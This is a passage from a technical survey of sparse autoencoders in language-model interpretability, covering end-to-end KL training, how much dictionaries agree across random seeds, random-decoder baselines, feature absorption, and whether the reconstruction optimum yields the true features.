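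Covariance doesn't fully capture how an error affects the model's output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes plateaus around real activations, where small changes barely affect the output. Synthetic activations built from SAE atoms lacked these plateaus, even when their statistics resembled those of real ones.

The later work explains most of Gurnee's gap, but that doesn't mean the SAEs are near-optimal for the model's loss. Their errors did about as much harm as noise with the same covariance as real activations. An SAE that prioritized what the model uses should do better, because its errors would fall mainly in directions that matter less to the model.

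### Training on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs for this purpose. They compared three objectives, each with an L1 penalty on the codes:

- **Local:** the usual squared error at the SAE's own layer.
- **End-to-end:** the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and its predictions with the SAE inserted.
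- **End-to-end with downstream reconstruction:** the same KL divergence, plus the squared error of the activations in all later layers.

The language model stays frozen in all three cases. The main experiments used layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, with 46,080 atoms and about 400 million tokens. The table first compares SAEs that add similar amounts of loss and then SAEs with similar L0.

| Objective | L0, at similar loss | Added loss | Atoms in use | L0, at similar L0 | Added loss |
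|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 0.145 | 26,000 | 42.8 | 0.228 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 0.144 | 22,000 | 39.7 | 0.099 |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 0.125 | 15,000 | 36.8 | 0.125 |

The local SAE needed about 2.5 times as many active atoms as the end-to-end SAE to reach the same loss. For L0 between 50 and 300, both types of end-to-end SAE increased the loss by less than 45% as much as local SAEs did. The local SAEs were therefore far from optimal for the model's loss, even in the third sense.

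End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Extra compute doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because neither doubling the training data nor raising the number of atoms to 76,800 noticeably helped the local SAEs.

The improvement in loss came with much worse reconstruction. The pure end-to-end SAE had a far higher squared error than the local one from layer 6 onward, although the final predictions were equally good. Adding downstream reconstruction brought the errors in the last layers close to the local SAE's. It also made the features more stable, whereas pure end-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds learned quite different features.

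Braun and colleagues found that, at similar added loss, the SAEs with downstream reconstruction had better automated interpretability scores than local SAEs in layers 2 and 6, and about the same in layer 10.

Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along single atoms of the SAEs from Braun and colleagues and measured the effect on the output. At a similar L0, the atoms of the pure end-to-end SAE had the weakest effect, the opposite of what one might expect if end-to-end training finds the features that matter most to the model. But they used only atoms that were inactive in the text, so the test measures the effect of adding a feature where it doesn't belong. An atom can have a weak effect there and still be essential where it is active.

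### A short fine-tune captures most of the gain

Karvonen asked whether SAEs need end-to-end training from the start. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error for 475 million tokens, then on an equal mix of squared error and KL for the last 25 million, rescaling the KL in every batch to keep the two parts equal. This mix includes the squared error at the SAE's own layer, which Braun and colleagues leave out of both their end-to-end objectives.

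Fine-tuning reduced the added cross-entropy loss by 20–50%, so these SAEs had been adding 1.25 to 2 times as much loss as they did afterward with the same architecture. On Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 atoms, the short fine-tune matched or beat full training on the mixed objective at k = 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time. It did worse at k = 20, where training hadn't converged.

Fine-tuning on KL alone gave almost the same loss but a much higher squared error. Adding the reconstruction term therefore barely worsens the model's predictions, at least when fine-tuning starts from an SAE trained in the usual way.

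Karvonen also improved a trained SAE by adding a small linear correction to its output, replacing x̂ with x̂ + UVx̂, where U and V are narrow matrices. The correction achieved about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning. Combining it with fine-tuning added little, so both seem to correct the same error.

The linear correction multiplies all the atoms and the bias by the same matrix, I + UV, and leaves every code unchanged. So more than half of the improvement requires no change in which atoms are active or how strongly. An SAE trained on squared error can have a clearly suboptimal loss even when its codes are nearly good enough to achieve a much lower one.

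*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead keeps the SAE fixed and fine-tunes the language model around it. This also lowers the loss, but it changes the model that the SAE is supposed to explain, so a low loss afterwards is not evidence that the SAE describes the original model well.

Better predictions didn't consistently improve scores on SAEBench. After fine-tuning, ReLU SAEs did better on sparse probing and RAVEL but worse on SCR, which Chanin advises against using. The changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and inconsistent.

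SAEs trained on the mixed objective from the start scored notably lower than ordinary SAEs on several tests, including RAVEL and absorption, despite a similar loss. Karvonen suggests this may be because KL training has to process whole texts in order, so each batch contains related activations, while ordinary training shuffles them. Larger batches made little difference in a fine-tuning test, but Karvonen didn't try them for full training. Another possibility is that these SAEs represent the model's computation more faithfully, and that the model's real features are harder to interpret than the benchmarks allow for. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

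### What the best possible loss would be

KL and squared error can't fall below zero, but cross-entropy with the SAE inserted can fall below the original model's. Suppose the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.4, partly because a misleading feature supports another token. If the SAE drops that feature and the probability rises to 0.5, the cross-entropy falls by 0.22. Loss recovered can then exceed 100%. An SAE trained on cross-entropy would be rewarded for correcting the model's mistakes, while KL penalises any departure from the model's predictions. KL is therefore the better objective for understanding the model as it is.

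Apart from the zero bound, most of the tools for judging squared error don't work for the KL. The certificates for L1 codes and the lower bounds in branch and bound need an error that is a convex function of the code. The KL is computed through the rest of the language model, so it generally isn't convex, even for a fixed dictionary. K-SVD doesn't work either, because a singular value decomposition finds the best new atom only for squared error. The counting bound for random data is also a bound on squared error, not on the KL. Without these bounds, the main evidence on how far a non-zero KL is from the best possible comes from comparing training runs.

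A KL of zero doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. Suppose the later layers only use the sum of two coordinates, which come from different computations. If the activation is (1, 0) and the SAE returns (0, 1), the predictions are identical and the KL is zero, but anyone reading the code would attribute the prediction to the wrong computation. Braun and colleagues added downstream reconstruction because an SAE might, in a related way, produce the right output through a part of the network that the original model doesn't use to produce it.

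*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a way to look for such problems by comparing three tests of transcoders trained on a model's MLP layers. The first replaces all the MLP layers and gives every transcoder the original model's activations as input. The second also replaces them all, but lets errors from earlier transcoders affect the inputs to later ones. The third replaces only one MLP layer at a time. If each transcoder reproduced its layer's computation exactly, all three tests would give similar results. A transcoder that had learned to compensate for errors elsewhere could do well in one test and badly in another.

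The same paper trained its transcoders on KL to match the method it compared them with, which decomposes the model's weights and also trains on KL. An earlier comparison used transcoders trained on squared error, so part of the other method's advantage could have come from the objective. Comparisons of SAE types also need to use the same objective for each type, since changing the objective alone can halve the added loss.

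*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) constrains the route during training. It first trains transcoders on the model's output, then fine-tunes them one layer at a time, from the last layer backwards, with fewer active features. The last transcoder still learns from the output, but each earlier one learns to predict the sparse features of the layer above it. But these targets are themselves learned, so if the later transcoders use a route that the model doesn't, the earlier ones will learn to support it.

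## Different dictionaries with nearly the same score

Even if an SAE's error is close to the best possible, other dictionaries with different atoms may do equally well. Researchers test for this by retraining the SAE from a different random seed, or by fixing part of an SAE at random values and training only the rest.

The score hardly depends on the seed. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with three seeds, the explained variance averaged 0.852, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The atoms vary much more. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) compared two BatchTopK SAEs of similar size on the same layer. Matching atoms had an average cosine of 0.74, or an angle of about 42 degrees.

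### Matching atoms between two runs

Researchers compare two dictionaries by pairing their atoms one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, as in the MCC. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, do this once with the encoder weights and once with the atoms. They count an atom as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and the cosine is at least 0.7 in both. Song and colleagues use only the atoms for pairing and report the average absolute cosine over all pairs.

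| Study | Activations | Atoms | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | 42% of atoms shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, one MLP | about 131,000 | 30% of atoms shared |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,384 | average cosine 0.82 (TopK), 0.47 (L1) |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | average cosine 0.79 (TopK), 0.57 (L1) |

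All these figures are far above chance, which for Pythia is a cosine of about 0.15.

Paulo and Belrose also trained nine SAEs with different seeds on the same Pythia activations, in the same order. About 35% of an SAE's atoms had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly with each additional seed, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero, so further runs may keep producing new atoms.

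Many of the unshared atoms are easy to interpret. For example, one SAE had an atom for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. The description of that atom predicted its activity with a score of 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to word fragments, and the two atoms had a similarity of only 0.10. Anyone who trained only the second SAE would have missed the citation atom.

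### Why the two studies disagree

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful decomposition but not a universal list, while Song and colleagues conclude that high consistency is achievable. They disagree partly because they measure consistency differently. If half the atoms match perfectly and the other half have a cosine of 0.6, the average cosine is 0.8, but only 50% of the atoms count as shared.

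The different measures probably don't explain the whole gap between the two results. In Paulo and Belrose's first pair of SAEs, the average similarity was 0.72 for atoms with the same partner both times and 0.33 for the rest, so the overall average was below Song and colleagues' 0.82. Song and colleagues also tried several sparsity settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest agreement, which for TopK on Pythia was k = 20, the smallest value they tried. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the number of atoms or k rises, and Song and colleagues used half as many atoms on Pythia. Training time would have had the opposite effect, because agreement rises with longer training and Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens, while Song and colleagues used 500 million.

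The studies also rank SAE types differently. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite, but many atoms in their L1 SAEs were never or almost never active, which lowered the average agreement. Averaging over only the active atoms would show how much of the reversal this explains.

### Rare atoms barely affect the score

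Common atoms are more reproducible than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia, atoms active on fewer than 2.4 of every million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for atoms active on more than 26,700 per million. But Paulo and Belrose also found frequently active atoms that appeared in only one run.

Squared error differs little between dictionaries that differ only in their rare atoms. In the synthetic data with unequal frequencies, the rarest 57% of features made up only about 1% of all activity. Two dictionaries could therefore share the same common features, have completely different rare ones, and differ in explained variance by only about one percentage point.

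*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gerasimov and co-authors found, on real activations, that the atoms that change with the random seed contribute little to reconstruction. These atoms also fall into small, reproducible subspaces, so different runs may produce different axes for the same subspace.

In their own experiment, Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared atom.

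| Training tokens | Shared with the 500-million-token SAE, BatchTopK | Same, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Loss recovered was already close to its final value with less training data. In one ReLU configuration, it was 99.3% with 5 million tokens and 99.5% with 500 million, but the SAE trained on 5 million tokens added about 40% more loss than the one trained on 500 million.

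Agreement between different seeds might be even lower than the table suggests. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matching atoms have the same index in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless both runs had started from the same weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved when two runs must agree. As the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it learns the same features as one trained on all of it, provided that

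- both minimise the same objective;
- their average losses converge to the same limit;
- training reaches the minimum;
- all minimisers have the same features, apart from their order.

Real SAEs could disagree because either of the last two conditions fails, or because there is too little data. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the loss, which would violate the third condition.

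### One dictionary, several codes

Even if every run learned the same dictionary, the codes could still differ. Nelson and colleagues proved this with a specially constructed dictionary. Its smallest version has four atoms in a plane:

$$a_1=(1,0),\quad a_2=(0,1),\quad a_3\approx(0.894,\,0.447),\quad a_4\approx(0.447,\,0.894).$$

With k = 2, the input (1, 1) equals a₁ + a₂, but it also equals 0.745a₃ + 0.745a₄. Both codes have zero error and share no atoms. The same is true of almost every other input in the plane, so one encoder could always use the first two atoms and another the last two. The theorem shows that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes, but not that trained dictionaries have this problem.

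Nelson and colleagues' approximate version of restricted isometry requires only that the active atoms of any two inputs, taken together, behave almost as if they were orthogonal. The four-atom dictionary fails this condition if some inputs use a₁ and a₂ and others use a₃ and a₄, because a₁ + a₂ − 0.745a₃ − 0.745a₄ is zero.

Nelson and colleagues proved that two SAEs that satisfy this condition have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign, if both have low enough error on every input. The theorem also requires varied data. For every atom, there must be two inputs that share only that atom, and the coefficients of each combination of atoms must vary in all directions. They checked the main argument in the proof assistant Lean, found that one of their original assumptions was too weak, and replaced it.

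Given its constants, the theorem applies at k = 40 only if the error is at most about 0.7% of the length of the longest input. The TopK SAE on Pythia-160M has a mean squared error of 0.166 on inputs of length 1. Its typical error is therefore about 41% of the input's length, so the theorem doesn't apply to this SAE.

The isometry condition is also only partly measurable. Nelson and colleagues measure how far the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between atoms are from 1, averaged over sets of 80 atoms. On Pythia, the average squared deviation was 0.183 for TopK, and the lowest was 0.114. Even at 0.114, several of the 80 eigenvalues could be zero, in which case the condition fails.

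### Lower error with less agreement

Nelson and colleagues compared four SAEs, starting with TopK and adding one change at a time. AbsTopK allows negative coefficients and keeps the k largest in absolute value. iSAE adds a penalty that pushes the eigenvalues towards 1. iSAE-ME also replaces the one-layer encoder with the five-step encoder whose lower error on Pythia showed that TopK is not optimal.

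Agreement between two SAEs' codes on an input is the number of active atoms they share, divided by the number active in at least one of them. The last column gives this overlap as a number of shared atoms out of k = 40.

| Activations | SAE | Squared error | Average cosine of atoms | Overlap of active atoms | Matching atoms out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 23 |
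| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 31 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 28 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 22 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 27 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 28 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 30 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 21 |

On both models, the SAE with the lowest error agreed least between runs, and the SAEs that agreed more than TopK had higher errors. None of the changes improved both error and stability on real activations.

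On the simpler of the two synthetic data sets, the five-step encoder's squared error fell almost to the optimum of zero, the average cosine of the atoms rose to 0.999, and the active atoms were almost identical between runs. On Pythia the error is still 0.148, and nobody knows how low it could go. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the optimiser stops in different places on different runs. Real activations might also have many equally good solutions, and the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

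OMP, a slower solver, didn't make the codes more consistent on Pythia. When Nelson and colleagues ran it on the two TopK dictionaries, the overlap of active atoms fell from 0.398 to 0.350. OMP's codes were most consistent on the iSAE dictionaries, with an overlap of 0.472, even though AbsTopK's atoms matched better. The penalty therefore seems to make the codes less ambiguous for a given dictionary, although iSAE's own encoder didn't benefit on Pythia.

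### Training around random directions

Korznikov and colleagues took a more drastic approach, asking how well an SAE can score if training can't freely choose its atoms or its encoder. They compared normal SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the atoms keep their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
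- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, and only its thresholds and the atoms learn.

They trained on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 atoms on Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 on Llama-3-8B. Their main comparison uses BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma with an L0 of 160. The best baseline scores were 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing with one atom, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, measured by RAVEL.

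No single baseline achieved all four scores. The explained variance and causal editing figures come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Fixed part | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: explained variance | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
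| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

The baselines are clearly worse at reconstruction than fully trained SAEs. On Gemma, the soft-frozen SAE leaves 21.5% of the variance unexplained, which is 45% more than the fully trained SAE's 14.8%. The frozen-decoder SAE leaves almost three times as much unexplained as the fully trained one. Full training had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 of Korznikov and colleagues' comparisons.

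The other scores separate the SAEs less well. Full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, though with three seeds a real difference could easily go undetected. Probing uses only the codes, which the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen, so a good probing score doesn't require good atoms. The editing score is almost uninformative on Llama, where one failed run explained none of the variance but still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the normal SAE of the same type.

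### How random is a soft-frozen dictionary?

The soft-frozen scores would be alarming if the atoms were still essentially random. Korznikov and colleagues argue that they are, because they correctly calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the random starting directions. But an atom can represent much of a feature without coming that close to it.

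Let s be an atom's starting direction and t any direction orthogonal to s, both of length 1. The atom

$$a=0.8\,s+0.6\,t$$

has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with s, so the constraint allows it. Its cosine with t is 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly orthogonal to any given feature, so training can bring every atom to a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature of its choice. Without training, even the nearest of 73,728 random atoms would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09.

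Several such atoms can together represent a feature well. If ten of them lean towards t and their starting directions are orthogonal to one another, the squared cosine between their sum and t is 3.6/4.24, or 85%. Ten untrained atoms would explain less than 10% of t. An L0 of 160 allows atoms to share features in this way, although nobody has checked whether those in the soft-frozen SAEs do.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits on Gemma. For each limit, the table adds the largest cosine a learned direction can have with a direction orthogonal to its starting direction. All these runs started from uniformly random directions. The frozen decoder in the previous table explained more variance because its random directions had the covariance of real activations.

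| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest cosine with an orthogonal direction | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Explained variance rises from 0.430 with fully frozen atoms to 0.691 with a limit of 0.95. Such a large gain from a small learned component counts against the idea that the soft-frozen SAE succeeds by combining random directions. The frozen decoder is the fairer test of random atoms, and it reconstructs poorly.

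The same arithmetic suggests one reason why runs with different seeds learn different atoms. If two atoms from different runs each have a cosine of 0.6 with t, their cosine with each other is only about 0.36, and Paulo and Belrose would count them as different features. Korznikov and colleagues found that the atoms of a normally trained JumpReLU SAE were still close to their starting directions after 10% of training, when its explained variance was already 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end. If some atoms never move much further, part of the difference between runs comes from their random initialization.

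### If many dictionaries score almost equally well

If many distinct dictionaries have errors within 1% of the optimum, proving that an SAE is within 1% would barely narrow down which one it had learned. Evidence for a particular atom would have to come from other sources, such as finding it again in other runs or experimenting on the language model. This matters most for rare features, because they affect the error least.

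Atoms found in only one run may still be meaningful. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 atoms on synthetic data with only 80 true features. The best-matching atoms had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features, but the average between two runs was 0.77. Each SAE had found nearly all the features, and the runs differed in how they used the spare atoms. SAEs trained on real models can also disagree because each has room for only some of the model's features.

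The best dictionary could be unique even if a thousand others have errors within 1% of the optimum. If separate runs produce different dictionaries with similar errors, that doesn't show that the runs are near the optimum, since they could all be stuck well above it.

Agreement between runs is also limited evidence that they have found the true features. In the example with two perpendicular features and only one atom, the atom with the lowest error points halfway between the features. Every successful run would find that mixture rather than either feature, whatever its seed.

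## Whether the optimum of reconstruction is the right target

Even if a dictionary and its codes have the lowest possible reconstruction error for a given m and k, the dictionary's atoms can differ from the features that produced the data, and in some simple cases they provably do. In those cases, a smaller optimality gap can mean a worse dictionary for interpretability.

### What a perfect solver returns

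Let a be a direction for "animal" and d a direction for "dog", orthogonal and of length 1. Half the inputs are animals other than dogs, with activation a, and half are dogs, with activation a + d. Two different dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly.

| Dictionary | Code for other animals | Code for dogs | Average L0 | Average sum of coefficients | Average squared error if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
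| a and d | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| a and (a + d)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, √2) | 1.0 | 1.21 | 0 |

The second dictionary is sparser by both counts, so a perfect solver returns it. Its first atom is active on cats and horses but never on dogs. Anyone who labels that atom "animal" and uses it to find animals will miss half of them. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the dog atom has absorbed the animal direction.

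The example ignores the SAE's bias. If the bias equals a, the single atom d suffices and the average L0 is 0.5. This works because every input is an animal. If more than a third of the inputs contain no animal (and have an activation of zero), the sparsest exact solution again has a bias of zero and the atoms a and (a + d)/√2.

The activations alone can't show that the second dictionary is wrong. A model with one variable for "animal" and another for "dog" produces the same activations as a model with separate variables for "dog" and "other animal". The two models differ in how later layers use those activations.

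Training can move gradually from the first dictionary to the second without ever increasing the error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recounts such a path, which Chanin and co-authors described in 2024. Along it, the dog atom gains a component δa, with δ growing from 0 to 1, and the animal atom's coefficient on dogs falls to 1 − δ. With unit-length atoms, the coefficients for a dog then add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41, so every step lowers the L1 penalty. A one-layer encoder can compute all these codes exactly, so the amortisation gap does not cause the problem.

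Chanin and co-authors also found absorption in a real SAE on Gemma-2-2B. One atom detected words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but did not activate on the word "short". An atom specific to that word activated instead. Removing this second atom lowered the model's score for the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to the other letters, while no other atom had an effect above 0.5. In a wider survey of SAEs, absorption rates averaged up to about 35% and rose with width and sparsity. Those rates cover only first-letter spelling and depend on three hand-set thresholds.

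### Conditions that every optimum satisfies

Dorrell shows that the example is typical of the joint L1 problem with non-negative codes. The result is a condition that every optimal dictionary has to meet. For two atoms i and j at an angle θ, divide i's coefficients by their average $\bar z_i$ over all inputs, then look only at the inputs where j is off. The condition requires

$$\min_{z_j=0}\frac{z_i}{\bar z_i}\ \le\ 1-\cos\theta\ \le\ \max_{z_j=0}\frac{z_i}{\bar z_i}.$$

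Dorrell's full condition treats all the other atoms together. If it fails, some small change to the solution lowers the loss.

Let i be "labrador" and j be "dog". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so both ends of the range are 0. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two atoms must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain separate atoms for a category and its subcategory if the subcategory's atom is active only when the category's is.

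Mutually exclusive categories satisfy the condition easily, and if each is off at least half the time, they satisfy it whatever the angle between their directions. This explains why a "maths" atom in a narrow SAE is replaced by atoms for geometry and topology in a wider one. Absorption also makes the categories mutually exclusive, by restricting the general atom to whatever has no atom of its own. If an optimal dictionary has a "dog" atom but no "labrador" atom, a similar condition on the reconstruction errors means that the "dog" atom has to include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are orthogonal.

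Splitting doesn't stop at natural categories. If an input uses two atoms, a single atom pointing at their weighted sum gives the same reconstruction with a smaller coefficient, because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. With unlimited atoms, there is therefore an L1 optimum that gives each input an atom of its own, except where several inputs lie on the same ray from the bias. Inputs within λ/2 of the bias need no atom. (Dorrell writes the penalty as 2λ, so the distance there is λ.)

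The problem also becomes convex in this limit. Dorrell replaces the codes of N inputs with the N × N matrix of their inner products. The loss is convex in this matrix. The only non-convex constraint is the cap on the number of atoms, which no longer matters once there are N(N + 1)/2 of them, or about 500 billion for a million activations. Every local optimum is then a global one, but deciding whether a matrix is a valid candidate is NP-hard, so convexity doesn't provide a fast algorithm.

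The inequality behind the splitting argument also gives a lower bound for the L1 problem at any width. For a given bias, an input at distance r > λ/2 from it must have an error plus penalty of at least λr − λ²/4. An SAE that attained this bound on every input would be provably optimal but useless for interpretation, because it would need an atom pointing exactly at each of those inputs.

Dorrell tested the conditions on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. On the SAE's training data, none of the 14 million pairs among 3,700 sufficiently active atoms violated the pairwise condition, and no violations appeared in the sampled sets of up to 100 atoms. There were also no pairwise violations on English Wikipedia, but there were some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, an atom for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical atom was. Violations also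 became more common as Dorrell applied the SAE to layers further from layer 8.

Passing the pairwise test is weak evidence that the SAE is near an optimum. Two rarely active atoms i and j are usually both off, so the lower end of the range is 0, and a single input with a strong coefficient for i and none for j is enough to raise the upper end above 2. The test therefore mainly detects atoms that are active only alongside another atom. It is more useful for checking whether a dictionary suits new data, which takes little compute.

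### Too few active atoms

Absorption needs a hierarchy among the features, but a low L0 can produce a wrong dictionary even when there is no hierarchy. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average and random correlations between their activations. An SAE with 50 atoms and an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every atom was a mixture of features, and the mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0.

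The true atoms are orthogonal, so keeping the largest coefficients gives the best sparse code, and the true dictionary's amortisation gap is zero. But its dictionary gap is at least 2.15, and its error is at least 79% above the optimum. The true dictionary would therefore look like the worse method on an L0-MSE frontier, even though it is correct.

A smaller case with two orthogonal features shows the mechanism. The first alone, the second alone and both together are equally common, always with coefficients of 1, and many other inputs contain neither. The dictionary has two atoms, and each input is approximated with one of them (k = 1). Tilting one atom by a small angle φ towards the other feature adds about φ² to the error when its own feature occurs alone, but removes about 2φ when both occur. For small angles the saving is larger, so the true dictionary isn't even a local optimum. It leaves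 25% of the total squared length unexplained, while the best dictionary leaves 9.5%. The best dictionary has one true atom and another with a cosine of 0.85 to its own feature and 0.53 to the other.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this result. They also started an SAE at the true solution for five features, with an average of 2 active, and set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved the SAE away from that solution, and its atoms gained positive components of features that tend to occur with their own feature and negative components of features that tend not to. Negative correlations are common in language, so an atom for French poetry might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

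Raising L0 later doesn't fully correct an SAE that started with too low an L0. On the 50-feature data, SAEs whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 recovered the features, while those whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong atoms. An L0 that stays too high also produces atoms that mix features, though many atoms remain correct. On the synthetic data, the average absolute cosine between atoms is lowest at the true L0, which suggests a way to choose L0 for real models. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen this way coincided with the best sparse probing results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

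In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) calculate when mixing concepts in one atom improves reconstruction in a toy model with orthogonal concepts that are either on or off. With three concepts, two atoms and k = 2, an atom for i + j is better than an atom for j alone exactly when i is present on more than half of the inputs that contain j. They stress that the benefit of mixing comes from joint occurrence, and that mixing can be optimal even when i and j are uncorrelated.

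This appears to contradict Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who found that mixing follows correlation. Much of the difference is probably due to the decoder bias in their SAEs, which the toy model lacks. The bias can supply the average amount of a missing concept. With a bias, the best share of concept i to add to j's atom is the covariance of i and j divided by the variance of j, so it is zero when the concepts are uncorrelated.

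### When better optimisation would help

In the cases above, the optimum itself is wrong. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) also studies training that stops short of the optimum. It assumes that features are so rare that they almost never occur together, and therefore approximates the loss by a sum of errors, one for each feature.

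Their example has two orthogonal features, two atoms and k = 1. The first atom responds to both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), and the second atom is dead. The total error is 1, although the optimum is 0. Adjusting the first atom can't lower the error, because no single direction can reconstruct two orthogonal features with less error. The dead atom receives no gradient, so training stops. Many training recipes revive dead atoms, which makes it possible to reduce the error further. The optimum is the right answer in this example.

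Tang and colleagues also show that an SAE can reach zero error without recovering any true feature. In a simple case, the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has four atoms along the diagonals of the plane. A ReLU encoder that uses the atoms as weights reconstructs every input exactly, yet no atom has a cosine above 0.71 with either feature. This solution uses two atoms for an input that needs only one, so a limit of k = 1 or an L1 penalty would rule it out. Their basic loss has no such penalty, so their result shows the risk of judging SAEs by error without L0.

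### Can a solver be too strong?

Bricken and colleagues distrusted the optimum for a different reason. They worried that an iterative solver might find features that the language model can't use. In a passage quoted in Stanford AI Lab's blog post, they point out that exact compressed sensing is NP-hard, so a neural network is surely not solving it. By this argument, a weak encoder usefully filters out such features, because if one linear layer and a threshold can't detect a feature, the model probably can't either, and the feature plays no part in its computation.

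NP-hardness adds little to this argument. OMP, FISTA and encoders with a hidden layer all run in polynomial time, and none solves the sparse coding problem exactly on every input. They are stronger than an SAE's encoder but may not be stronger than the rest of the language model.

The usual reply is that later layers aren't limited to one linear step. Each neuron in the next layer applies a non-linearity to a weighted sum, and further layers process the results. Even one non-linearity makes a large difference in an example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, where two rarely active features share a single dimension. A linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, while a ReLU readout explains almost all of the variance as the features become rarer. A step of FISTA is itself a linear map followed by a threshold, so a stack of layers could in principle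 carry out several steps, though this doesn't show that later layers do so.

Other results support Bricken and colleagues. The survey cites a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them. A model might therefore store information that it lacks the width to use. Experiments with matching-pursuit SAEs on synthetic data also showed that a stronger encoder can exploit accidental overlaps between features.

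A weak encoder does not reliably show which features the model can access. It is trained on reconstruction, so it may detect directions that no later layer uses. It may also miss a feature that later layers recover with two non-linear steps. Whichever solver found a feature, testing whether the model uses it requires changing the feature and observing the effect on the model.

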